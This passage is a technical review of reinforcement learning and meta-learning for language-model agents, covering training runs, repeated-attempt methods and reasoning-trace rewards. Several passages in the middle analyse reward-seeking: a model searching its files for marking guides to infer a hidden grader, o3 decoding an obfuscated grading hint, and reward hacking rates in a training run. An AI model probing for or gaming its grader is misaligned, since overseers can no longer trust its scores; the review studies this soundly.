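Xiaomi's LLM-Core team describes a large agentic run in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Coding makes up 68% of the RL tasks, visual design 13%, general tool use 12%, cybersecurity 4%, and context following 3%. For each update, the team draws 1,568 prompts and has the model attempt each one 16 times. This produces about 25,000 transcripts, averaging 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each.

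The outer algorithm is GRPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as fast becoming the standard for training agents. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the update rule is the same for agents as for single answers, although an agent's transcript contains the environment's replies as well as the model's own text. The two groups that introduced deep meta-RL in 2016 used different outer algorithms and got similar results, so using GRPO does not undermine the comparison.

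The context window takes the place of the hidden state. The trainer clears the context and resets the environment before each attempt. In the coding experiments of *Li²SAO* (2026), each attempt runs in its own container, an isolated copy of a software project at a fixed point in its history.

### One attempt instead of a series

In the *MiMo-V2.6* run, none of the 16 attempts at a task has access to the others. If three pass and 13 fail, the contrast changes the weights but never appears in any attempt's context. Meta-RL divides the same amount of practice differently. When Jiang and colleagues compared the two methods, they used 24 attempts per task for each, running them independently for ordinary RL and as eight trials of three successive attempts for meta-RL.

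Ordinary agentic RL can reward a model for exploring and correcting itself within an attempt, because what the model finds out at step 10 can improve its work at step 100 and raise its score. This training doesn't reward the model for sacrificing one attempt to learn something useful for the next.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter language model on tasks that included writing code and crossing a grid without falling into holes. They then sampled 16 next actions from both the trained model and the original in the same situations partway through an attempt. The trained model's actions were better in only 46.8% of the coding situations and 42.8% of the grid situations.

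The result reversed when the researchers inserted a mistake at the previous step. The trained model then chose better actions in 67.3% of coding situations and 65.7% of grid situations. Continuing from such mistakes, it solved 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original model, and 51.3% of the grid games, compared with 38.6%. So training on single attempts improved adaptation within a task. But it may not have produced a general learning algorithm, because a model that had only learned fixes for familiar mistakes could get the same results.

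The benefit also depended on how many steps the model could take. With a tight limit, the trained model's advantage shrank, and on some tasks the original model did better. One would expect this if much of the gain comes from correcting mistakes, which takes extra steps. RL-squared networks also adapted their exploration to the length of their training trials.

### A score that arrives after the attempt

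An RL-squared network receives each reward as input at the next step, but in most agentic runs the score is computed only after the attempt ends. In *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), each research task is one episode, and a judge scores the report against a list of criteria after the episode ends. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), which covers training on software repairs, the reward is whether an evaluation script passes or fails.

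The bandit networks fell to chance without their reward input, but a coding agent has a partial substitute in error messages and the output of the tests it runs. Some parts of the score leave no such evidence. For a subset of its coding tasks, Xiaomi multiplies the test result by two marks:

$$R = R^{\text{test}} \cdot S^{\text{sol}} \cdot S^{\text{beh}}$$

$S^{\text{sol}}$ is a score for the quality of the solution, and $S^{\text{beh}}$ is a score for how the model went about the work. If a solution passes every test but gets scores of 0.8 and 0.5, its reward is 0.4, and the test output would be the same if the reward were 1.

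For its other coding tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* uses a grading model that compares the 16 attempts and shifts credit towards the better of those that passed. Suppose four pass, giving each an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the grader halves the weight of two of them and rescales to keep the total the same, the better two end up with 1.0 and the other two with 0.5. This adjustment depends on the other 15 attempts, which the model cannot see while it works.

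Experimenters can restore the missing input by putting information about grading in the prompt. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes one such test of OpenAI's o3 model. A version from late in RL training worked out a grading hint even when the researchers had encoded it in a notoriously hard-to-follow programming language. The test measures how a model responds to a visible reward rule, which ordinary training seldom provides.

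### A prompt that describes the task

A player can't tell one two-armed bandit from another before pulling an arm, whereas an agentic task usually opens with a written request. The cybersecurity tasks in *MiMo-V2.6* are an extreme case. The model has to construct an input that crashes a program, and the prompt specifies the type of fault and the function where the crash must happen. The grader checks exactly those two things, so the model knows from the start what earns reward and only has to work out how to cause the crash.

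Software repair tasks leave the agent more to discover. When Xiaomi uses a language model to write a bug description from the finished fix, it instructs that model to omit details that would reveal the solution, so the agent has to find the fault by reading and running the code. But the team also compares the hidden tests with the description and revises or removes any test that checks for something the description doesn't mention, which leaves the agent much less uncertain about the grader than about the code.

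A bandit player can do well only by learning which action earns reward. When a request already implies what earns reward, a language model can do well by following instructions and investigating its environment, without estimating how the grader works. Training therefore selects for different behavior in the two cases.

### A network that has already learned from text

RL-squared starts from random weights, so any learning ability in the trained network must come from the outer loop. But a language model can already learn in context before RL begins. Xiaomi's larger model had already trained on 30 trillion tokens, then on a mixture of data that included records of agents at work, and then briefly on demonstrations. Its ability to recover from a failed command could come from any of these stages. Finding out what RL added requires comparing a model with its pre-RL version, as Zhu and colleagues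 did.

Pretraining also helps avoid the trap in which many RL-squared networks learned to stop exploring. A pretrained language model can already run a test, read the output and change its plan at least some of the time, so RL has something to reinforce. Xiaomi's team added the agent records partly to widen the range of behaviour available to RL. By contrast, a common form of GRPO penalises the model for moving its probabilities away from those of a reference model, which should make RL less likely to produce a wholly new way of working.

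Pretraining also gives the model a prior over what graders tend to check, whereas a network trained on bandit tasks has to learn its prior over payouts from those tasks.

### The grader as a hidden variable

Researchers often describe an agentic task as a partially observable decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the state. In *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), the state consists of the environment, the history of the attempt and the prompt. To describe a model that infers what a task rewards, one can add the grader, $g$, as a part of the state that the model never sees. Training then draws a prompt and a grader together, and the objective becomes

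$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,g)\sim \mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r_g(x,y)\,]$$

The policy does not receive $g$, so its choices can depend on the grader only through the prompt and the environment's replies. The belief $b(g)$ is the probability of each grader given the transcript so far. Bayes' rule updates this belief after each reply, just as a Bayes-adaptive policy's belief about which task it faces is updated.

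The best submission maximises the expected score, $\sum_g b(g)\,r_g(x,y)$. A reply changes the belief only if it is more likely under one grader than under another. A syntax error is equally likely under every grader, so it helps the model fix its program but gives no information about the marking. The model can learn a great deal about the marking from a marking guide left in a folder.

Suppose the task is to analyse some sales data. In training, a script that checks the figures in a plain table graded 70% of requests like this one, and a language model that marks a written explanation graded the other 30%. A table scores 1 with the script and 0 with the model grader, while an explanation scores 0 with the script and 1 with the model grader. A model that always hands in a table earns 0.70 on average.

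The model could first search its files for signs of how its work will be graded. Suppose this check identifies the right grader 90% of the time and reduces the reward by 0.05, perhaps because the trainer penalises long transcripts. The check points to grader 1 with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, which raises the belief in grader 1 to 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95. It points to grader 2 with probability 0.34, which raises the belief in grader 2 to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. In both cases the model should act on the result, so checking first gives an expected reward of 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85.

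If grader 1 marks 97% of such requests, always handing in the table earns an expected reward of 0.97. A check that points to grader 2 raises the probability of grader 2 from 0.03 to only about 0.22, so the model should still hand in the table. Since the check cannot change the decision, the penalty for running it only lowers the expected reward, to 0.92.

| Share of requests marked by grader 1 | Best reward without checking | Best reward after checking |
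|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

A habit of finding out what is graded therefore helps only if the model is still uncertain after reading the prompt. Suppose half of all training tasks are mathematics problems with exact answers and the other half are essays marked by a language model. The model can tell from each prompt which grader applies, so checking never helps. Adding more kinds of recognisable task, each with its own grader, does not change this. Checking becomes useful when requests that look alike have different graders.

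Even then, something in the environment has to reveal which grader applies. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training that alternates between two reward rules. In one phase, any correct answer earns its reward. In the other, once the model solves a problem often enough, correct answers that exceed a length budget earn nothing. The task looks the same in both phases, so the best a model can do within an attempt is to compromise between the two rules. In Moonshot's test, this training shortened the model's answers by 25 to 30% with little effect on its scores. Answers also got shorter in subjects outside the training, which fits a fixed habit better than a fresh inference about each grader.

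The model may also have an option that satisfies either grader. Suppose approach Z, a correct table with a short explanation, scores 0.90 on average under both. At the 70/30 split, handing in Z without checking earns 0.90, while checking first and picking the best of the three earns 0.886. A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* suggests that something like this happens in practice, because with complex graders and realistic prompts, the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants.

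Training may also fail to find a checking habit that would increase reward. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) divides an agent's behaviour into choosing actions and updating beliefs, and checking requires both. At the 70/30 split, a model that checks but ignores the result earns 0.65, compared with 0.70 without checking. Checking increases reward only if the model uses the result more than a quarter of the time. Below that rate, the outer loop trains the model to check less, as it reduced exploration in the bandit with a safe arm.

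The calculation gives the policy that earns the most reward in training, but not the reason a network follows it. A network could check for a marking guide because it aims at the score, or out of habit. If it aims at the score, its behaviour should change when its belief about the grader changes, and researchers at OpenAI use this to measure reward-seeking.

### How far current training meets the conditions

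Of the five conditions for a general learner, current training most clearly meets the memory condition. *SWE-Universe* allows 200 turns and a context of 128,000 tokens. *Li²SAO* allows 300 turns with the same context size and compresses the history to fit. Xiaomi trained with contexts of up to a million tokens. That is ample for one attempt, but ten attempts of average length would not fit.

The number of tasks also looks sufficient. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 environments built from real software projects, plus terminal and search tasks, and *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports about 120,000 environments for coding agents. In *MiMo-V2.6*, 30 updates would draw about 47,000 prompts. These counts are within or above the range where small networks switched to general learning, but a language model is far larger and may need more.

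Current training only partly meets the requirement for variety, since two-thirds of Xiaomi's tasks are coding. Still, there is some evidence of transfer. Xiaomi's earlier model improved at mathematics and general reasoning after RL on coding agents. For the newer model, the team varied the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, during training. The model's average success rate on three harnesses it had not trained with rose from about 50% to 66%. However, a harness normally comes with instructions, so a model can use a new one without much trial and error.

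Variety among graders matters more for the claim that models learn to infer what a task rewards. Moonshot's team uses several sets of grading criteria to keep the model from exploiting any single one. The model has no reason to check which set applies if the context makes it clear. But if the model could find out only by searching, this safeguard also gives it more reason to investigate the grader.

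Agentic tasks give a model plenty of feedback about the environment but little about its score, and developers work to keep it that way. Xiaomi's team deletes test results and build logs left over from setting up a task, blocks network access, and has an agent search for remaining leaks until it finds none. This is mainly to stop the model from copying existing solutions, but it also removes evidence about the grader. Confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2% of transcripts throughout the run.

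Training only partly meets the condition that the network cannot tell tasks apart at the start. The prompt usually specifies what the user wants, and often what the grader will check, but not where a bug is or how an unfamiliar program behaves. This favours learning about the environment over learning about the reward.

The objective counts later steps within an attempt but not later attempts, so current training meets the last condition only within a single transcript. Developers could change this without a new algorithm, because GRPO needs only a transcript and a score, and a transcript can hold several attempts at the same task.

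## Language models trained across repeated attempts

Since late 2025, several groups have applied the RL-squared method to language models, using the context window as memory between attempts. To find out what this adds, they also trained copies of the same model on single attempts and compared the two versions.

### Five training games and two unfamiliar ones

ORBIT, the method in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, started from the openly available Qwen3 language models. The training games were Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed hidden habits. Each trial had three attempts at the same task, and the reward was the number of successes. The prompt specified that the task stayed the same and that the attempts shared a fixed budget of steps. Training took only 100 weight updates.

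The tests used two games that were not in training, with 256 versions of each. In Maze, the model sees only the four cells next to it and has to find the goal. In Mastermind, it has three guesses to find a code of three different digits from 1 to 6. After each guess, it learns how many digits are correct and in the right place, and how many are in the code but in the wrong place. The table gives the 8-billion-weight model's success rate on the third attempt.

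| Game | Before RL | Single-attempt RL | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

In Maze, single-attempt RL produced 23 of ORBIT's 33 points of improvement. In Mastermind it produced none, because the game limits how many codes a player can solve in one attempt. There are 120 possible codes, and a first guess can be right for only one of them. Each wrong guess has eight possible replies, so there are at most eight different second guesses and 64 third guesses. A perfect player can therefore solve at most 73 codes, or 61%, within a single attempt. To do much better, a player has to carry clues from one attempt to the next. A perfect player with the clues from six earlier guesses would solve nearly every code on the third attempt, so ORBIT's 59% is a large improvement but still far from optimal.

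Larger models gained more from this training, mostly on the third attempt. The first attempt improved only a little, and could get worse for the largest model, which has 14 billion weights. One would expect this if the model used its first attempt to gather information. The largest model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a far more expensive model from December 2025. But the comparison between sizes used each model's best checkpoint, chosen by its third-attempt success on the test games themselves, so the results look somewhat better than they would on fresh games.

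### Learning from written reflections

LaMer, the method of Jiang and colleagues, adds a written reflection between attempts. After a failure, a prompt tells the model that it did not complete the task, shows it the record of the attempt, and asks what went wrong and what to do differently. The reflection goes into the context for the next attempt, and the trainer rewards it according to how well the later attempts go. The model therefore sees the outcome of each attempt, which it usually doesn't in ordinary agentic training, and can use it in the next one.

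Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get a box permanently stuck in a corner. The MineSweeper board was 6 by 6 with three mines, and Webshop is a simulated online shop. The comparison model was trained with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO for agents that take many steps. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved at least once.

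| Task | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary RL | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Ordinary RL | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | Ordinary RL | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

After three attempts, LaMer was ahead by 11.8 points on Sokoban, 19.3 on MineSweeper and 13.9 on Webshop. It did worse on the first attempt on MineSweeper and Webshop, which is consistent with having learned to give up some early success to gain information.

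The results have another possible explanation. A task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, so a model can raise its score by varying its attempts, without learning from its failures. If the ordinary model's three attempts at each MineSweeper board had been independent, each with a 52% chance of success, it would have solved 89% of the boards at least once. It solved 55.1%, so it mostly failed the same boards again. Jiang and colleagues also found that ordinary RL made the model's attempts more uniform, while LaMer kept more of the original model's variety. Some of LaMer's advantage probably comes from that variety.

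Variety is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the results also depended on what the memory contained. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the reflections in the context, the trained model solved 56.4% of the Sokoban puzzles within three attempts. When they kept only the raw record of actions, it solved 34.8%, worse than ordinary RL. Reflections alone also worked better than reflections and the record together on all three tasks. A short note about what went wrong seems to be easier for a small model to use than a long transcript.

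The pattern also depends on the starting model. Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) trained with LaMer solved 17.6% of Sokoban puzzles on the first attempt and 20.3% within three attempts, compared with 5.9% and 6.3% after ordinary RL. Most of the advantage appeared on the first attempt, when the model had no earlier attempts to learn from, so in this case the training mainly made it better at Sokoban.

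Jiang and colleagues tested transfer in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, by training on four kinds of chore and testing on two others. On chores that involved cooling an object, the LaMer model succeeded 81.0% of the time and the ordinary RL model 58.1%. On chores with two objects to move, the rates were 50.2% and 36.0%. This is a milder test than ORBIT's unfamiliar games because the transfer is within one simulated household. LaMer training took about twice as long as ordinary RL because the attempts in a trial have to run one after another.

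### Which attempts count

In LaMer, a discount factor sets how much credit an early attempt gets for a later success. Jiang and colleagues got the best results with 0.6 on Sokoban and Webshop and 0.9 on MineSweeper. A higher factor gives an exploratory first attempt more credit for the later successes it makes possible, and in MineSweeper even a losing attempt shows where a mine is.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, went further and rewarded each attempt for its improvement on the one before. If $R_n$ is the score of attempt $n$, the total over three attempts is

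$$(R_1 - 0) + (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) = R_3$$

The early scores cancel out. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, a model that fails twice and then succeeds gets a total of 1, the same as a model that succeeds all three times. ORBIT's rule would give them 1 and 3. Yang and colleagues also discount later attempts, so early successes still count for something in practice, but the model has much less reason to play safe at the start.

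Yang and colleagues' Qwen3-4B model solved 66.4% of Webshop tasks on the first attempt and all of them by the fifth. On Sokoban, it went from 40.6% to 77.3%. When they replaced the improvement reward with a LaMer-style sum of scores, the gain over successive attempts at Webshop fell to about 0.8 points.

Yang and colleagues' comparison with LaMer is harder to interpret. In their tests, LaMer solved 68.8% of Sokoban puzzles and 70.3% of Webshop tasks, while ordinary RL with GiGPO solved 71.9% and 79.7%. Jiang and colleagues had found LaMer well ahead on both. Both groups used the same base model and trials of three attempts, but Yang and colleagues tested over more attempts, up to ten in ALFWorld, which gives an ordinary model more chances to succeed. The benefit of training across attempts therefore depends on the details of the training and the test.

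MAGE also trains the model against opponents whose type it must infer. In tic-tac-toe, the model plays three games against an opponent drawn from a group that includes search programs, players with a favourite pattern, and random players, and the prompt does not reveal which it is facing. MAGE won 67.2% of its final games against the search program, compared with 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for ordinary RL. A version trained against only that program did slightly better against it, but adapted more slowly to a stronger version of the program. Small transformers trained on too few tasks similarly relied on memorised answers rather than general learning.

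### Gathering information and using it

A model could fail to improve over a trial because its early attempts reveal too little, or because it does not use what they reveal. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of text games to tell the two apart. The model plays ten different games that share a hidden regularity, instead of repeating one task. In one version, the model must guess a number between 1 and 1,000, and the prompt does not mention that the answer is always one of the same three numbers. Each guess gets the reply "higher", "lower" or "correct", and a correct answer on guess $t$ earns $1 - 0.02t$.

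They trained Qwen3-8B on single games and on sequences of ten games. The table shows the total reward over ten games (the maximum is about 10) and how the reward changed from the first game to the last.

| Game | Before RL | Single-game RL | Sequence RL | Change over sequence, single-game RL | Change over sequence, sequence RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.23 | 3.36 | 5.78 | −11% | +75% |
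| Mastermind | 4.32 | 5.12 | 7.13 | −18% | +3% |
| Hangman | 3.47 | 5.53 | 6.48 | −5% | +5% |
| Word ladder | 5.35 | 8.80 | 9.20 | −2% | +1% |
| Secretary | 4.58 | 7.07 | 7.60 | +3% | +24% |
| Wordle | 2.54 | 3.26 | 6.23 | −61% | +11% |

In word ladder, the player turns one word into another step by step, and in the secretary game, the player sees candidates one at a time and has to stop at the best. Sequence RL earned the most reward on every game. Mittal and colleagues take this as evidence of adaptation, but the last column supports that reading much better for number guessing and the secretary game than for Mastermind or Hangman. In Mastermind and Hangman, the model did almost as well in the first game as in the last, so its advantage there must come from something other than experience within the sequence, such as better general play or knowledge of the regularities used in training.

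The sequence-trained model's number-guessing score is also lower than a player could get while ignoring the pattern. Repeatedly halving the range finds any number up to 1,000 in at most ten guesses, which earns at least 0.8 per game. In the versions with a range of about 10,000, it takes at most 14 guesses and earns at least 0.72. This strategy would therefore earn at least 7.2 over ten games, while the model earned 5.78, so the model learned to use the pattern before it could reliably play the basic game.

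Mittal and colleagues also had one model play the first part of a sequence and another continue from its history. If the same second model continues from two different histories, any difference in later rewards comes from the quality of the information gathered. If different second models continue from the same history, the difference comes from how well each one uses it. In number guessing, histories from the sequence-trained model led to later rewards between 0.7% and 17.4% higher than histories from the model trained on single games. Given the same history, the sequence-trained model earned between 13.0% and 30.1% more than the other model. Most of the benefit in this game therefore came from using information better, which makes sense because every solved round reveals the answer anyway. The balance varied in other games.

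To test transfer to new games, they trained on three of four games and tested on the fourth. The model did 14% better on average than before RL. The gains were about 20% on number guessing and Hangman but only 2% on the secretary game. They did not report this test for a model trained on single games, so we can't tell how much of the transfer came from training on sequences.

### How current models explore

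In early work on exploration by language models, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) studied bandit games and found that robust exploration was rare, according to the summary in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026). Smaller models also explored poorly in later tests on harder tasks. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple rules that explore first and then exploit beat the models on every task and at every budget. When searching for the highest point on a curve, a typical model settled near an early peak and spent most of its remaining queries there.

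Larger models explore much more when asked to. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 100 steps in simulated worlds with no task, and measured what share of the important places, objects and possible actions each model found. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% and GPT-4.1 found 49.3%. Giving a small model notes from Claude's exploration raised its success rate on tasks in the same world by 8.6 points. Notes from the small models' own exploration lowered it slightly.

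The best evidence on recent models comes from Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*. They simulated a laboratory search for the best of 160,000 protein-like candidates. Each model has 60 noisy measurements and can use each one to test a new candidate or retest one that looked good. They compared five models with a simple rule that tries small changes to its best candidate so far and repeats a fixed number of measurements.

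On a synthetic problem where the best candidate had a value of 8.76, the rule's final choice averaged 7.87, and 24% of its measurements were repeats. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 7.67 with 44% repeats, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 7.62 with 75%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 7.69 with 14%. The rule had an advantage because Karim and Keon chose its number of repeats after seeing which worked best. On two real protein datasets, GPT-6.1 Sol's average results were higher than the rule's, though its lead on one was uncertain.

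A list of untried candidates helped the models that repeated too often. A running summary of their measurements changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points, so losing track of their results was not the cause. On one protein problem, DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements, because most of the new ones it proposed were invalid. Exploration in this setting depends on having good ideas about what to try, as well as on weighing new information against immediate reward.

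Recent models can also fail to look for a pattern that nobody mentions. In the number-guessing game with three recurring answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept halving the full range in game after game. This may be a reasonable default, since nothing in the game requires a model to assume that separate games are related. In a version that hinted at a pattern, Gemini 2.5 Flash noted that all the earlier answers had fallen between 1,461 and 2,278, but still opened with 5,365 as before. It had the relevant information and did not act on it.

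### What single-attempt training leaves out

Single-attempt RL can reduce exploration when nothing in the task rewards it. Ye and colleagues trained two models only to complete tasks and tested how well they explored freely before and after. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of the important features before RL and 18.8% afterwards, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 22.2% to 12.6%. When they mixed in one exploration exercise for every five ordinary tasks, with a reward for features found, Qwen3-4B's average success on ordinary tasks was 77.2%, compared with 73.9% after task training alone. When the model could explore freely before starting the task, the averages were 79.5% and 73.5%. This improvement came without training across attempts, so a designer can also encourage exploration by rewarding it directly.

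Single-attempt RL makes models more likely to do something new after a failure. In the ORBIT experiments, when the 8-billion-weight model failed its first attempt, it reached an average of 1.64 new states in its second attempt before RL, 4.11 after single-attempt RL and 4.69 after ORBIT training. Single-attempt RL thus produced about four-fifths of the increase seen with ORBIT training. But a model that moves more effectively will also reach more new states, whether or not it uses what it learned from the failure.

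To test what ordinary RL leaves out, Jiang and colleagues gave their ordinary RL model the same reflections and records of earlier attempts that LaMer uses. The model's success within three attempts rose by 3.8 points on Sokoban and 5.3 on MineSweeper, and fell by 1.2 on Webshop. Access to the history closed about a third of the gap to LaMer on Sokoban, about a quarter on MineSweeper and none on Webshop. The rest of LaMer's advantage came from training the model on whole trials.

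For small models, ordinary RL produces much of the improvement when better play within a single attempt is enough, as in Maze or word ladder, but little when success depends on information from earlier attempts, as in Mastermind. In that second case, training also has to reward success in later attempts. These experiments used models with 4 to 14 billion weights and mostly games that last a few dozen steps, and ORBIT trained on only five games. The prompts also stated the goal, and in LaMer they told the model when it had failed, so the models were learning how an environment works and had little need to infer what it rewards.

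Large models may not need this kind of training. GPT-5.2 matched the 14-billion-weight ORBIT model without ORBIT's training, so greater scale or some other part of its development can produce a comparable ability. The comparison doesn't show which of these was responsible, or whether training created the ability or brought out one the pretrained model already had.

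## Reasoning traces as learning episodes

In the experiments with repeated attempts, each attempt was a complete game, and the model saw the result. A language model can also make several attempts before it gives any answer. After RL on mathematics and code, models write a long chain of thought, or reasoning trace, in which they try an approach, doubt it, go back and try another. Some researchers treat one trace as a meta-RL trial. If they are right, training that allows only one answer per task can still produce a model that learns within a task, because the trial takes place within the trace.

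Setlur, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LLM test-time compute involves solving a meta-RL problem*, treat each problem $x$ as its own MDP. The states, actions and transitions work the same way for every problem, but the reward function $r(x,\cdot)$ differs, and the model does not know it. The reasoning trace then divides into several practice episodes and a final answer. Each approach the model tries is an episode, its check of its own result replaces the reward input, and switching to another approach is the adaptation.

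*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similar idea in the same month and reported behaviour in leading models that looked like in-context search. Even a remark such as "Wait, is that correct?" may contribute to this search. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that such remarks put the model's internal uncertainty into text, where later steps can use it.

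### Switching between three methods

Suppose exactly one of three methods gives the right answer to a problem. After reading the problem, the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it has to answer using only one method, it should pick the first, and it will be right half the time.

Now let the model check each result before answering. The check rejects a wrong answer 80% of the time and never rejects a right one, and after a rejection the model moves on to the next method. If method 2 is the right one, the model reaches it only when the check has caught one wrong answer. If method 3 is right, the check has to catch two. The accuracy is

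$$0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.868$$

Accuracy rises from 0.50 to about 0.87, and the model tries 1.53 methods per problem on average. The model's belief changes as it would in a bandit. If method 1 is rejected, the probabilities of the three methods become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. If method 1 passes, its probability rises to 0.83 and the model should answer. Trying method 2 as well could not change the answer, because even if both passed, method 1 would still be more likely, at 0.60 against 0.36.

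The gain depends on how good the check is. If it also rejects 10% of right answers, accuracy falls to 0.79, and if it rejects half of them, switching does no better than submitting the first result. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) finds the same limit in real models. Over repeated rounds of self-correction, accuracy levels off below what a perfect verifier would allow, because the model sometimes mistakes a right answer for a wrong one and replaces it.

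Checking an answer also has to be easier than finding one. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared two tasks using Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers into an equation that hits a target. The model was better at checking these equations than at finding them, and RL that scored only the final answer made its traces longer and more accurate. Models trained with a budget of at most about 1,000 tokens kept improving at budgets 8 to 16 times larger. In multiplication of long numbers, the model could hardly check its work, and 16 times more computation raised accuracy by no more than 2%. After fine-tuning on examples that included checks, RL on multiplication lengthened the traces and improved the results, as it had in Countdown.

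This is evidence that ordinary outcome reward can strengthen the inner loop if the model starts with a usable check. Much of the effect comes from failed traces. RL lowers the probability of a short trace that ended in a wrong answer, and some of that probability moves to longer traces with one more check. When the *e3* experiments removed this part of the update, the model checked its work less often and its attempts became less varied.

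### Rewarding progress through a trace

Outcome reward gives every token in a successful trace the same credit, whether or not it helped. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) first studied the effect of this on a 32-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by training on its traces. They split the model's traces into episodes at words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", stopped the model after each episode and made it answer. On problems where the model wrote 6 to 10 episodes, accuracy improved with each one. Where it wrote 41 to 45, further episodes often did not help and sometimes lowered accuracy. Stopping after fewer episodes and taking a majority vote over several answers did better, although a long trace has room for the same strategy.

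They measure the waste as regret:

$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} J(\pi^*_j) - J(\mu \mid z_{0:j})\right]$$

Here $J(\mu \mid z_{0:j})$ is the chance that the model answers correctly if it has to stop after episodes $z_0$ to $z_j$, and $J(\pi^*_j)$ is the highest chance any policy could have by then. Suppose two traces both end in the right answer, and the chance of success goes 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 in one and 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1.0 in the other. Both traces get the same outcome reward, but if $J(\pi^*_j) = 1$ for every $j$, their regrets are 1.4 and 2.4.

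Nobody knows the best possible policy, so Qu and colleagues train on a substitute, which they call progress. An episode's progress is the rise in the chance of success that it brings:

$$r_{\text{prg}}(z_j; c) = J(\mu \mid c, z_j) - J(\mu \mid c)$$

where $c$ is the text before the episode. Meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT) maximises the outcome reward plus $\alpha$ times the sum of these terms. After their first episodes, the two traces above earn 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, 0, 0.8. The totals are equal, but each episode gets credit only for its own rise, so the idle episodes in the second trace earn no bonus.

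In the RL version, the trainer cuts a trace at a random point, and the model then answers immediately in some samples and continues reasoning in others. GRPO compares the scores of all the samples, so continuing gains an advantage only if it scores higher than stopping. A simpler version fine-tunes the model on successful traces, each cut off where its accumulated progress was highest.

On five mathematics benchmarks, MRT raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-weight model from 44.9% to 47.1%, while GRPO raised it to 46.0%. A second model of the same size, which had already had RL, went from 54.5% to 55.9% with MRT and 55.0% with GRPO. Qu and colleagues correctly describe MRT's gain as two to three times GRPO's, but the difference is only about one percentage point. The saving in tokens was larger, with MRT 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as outcome-reward training at the same accuracy.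 Its regret also stayed lowest at up to twice the training budget. A plain penalty on length cut the second model's accuracy to 50.8%.

*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026), a successor to MRT, identifies a flaw in MRT's bonus. MRT in effect rewards each segment with the final outcome minus the chance of success at the segment's start. A trace that goes straight from a 0.5 chance of success to a right answer gets 0.5. One that first drops to 0.1 and then recovers gets 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, so training can reward recovery from setbacks that the model caused itself. SHAPE instead rewards the change in the chance of success across each segment, which gives −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5 for the detour, and discounts long segments. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, with average tokens per answer in brackets, from Ai and colleagues' own runs of all three methods.

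| Starting model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1% (6,111) | 51.9% (4,632) | 54.7% (4,165) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.6% (5,416) | 57.1% (4,238) | 59.4% (3,765) |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% (9,650) | 74.2% (8,295) | 77.5% (7,404) |

In these runs, MRT was more accurate than GRPO with only one of the three models, but it used 14% to 24% fewer tokens with all three. The token saving therefore looks more reliable than the accuracy gain.

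### Training with uncertainty about the answer

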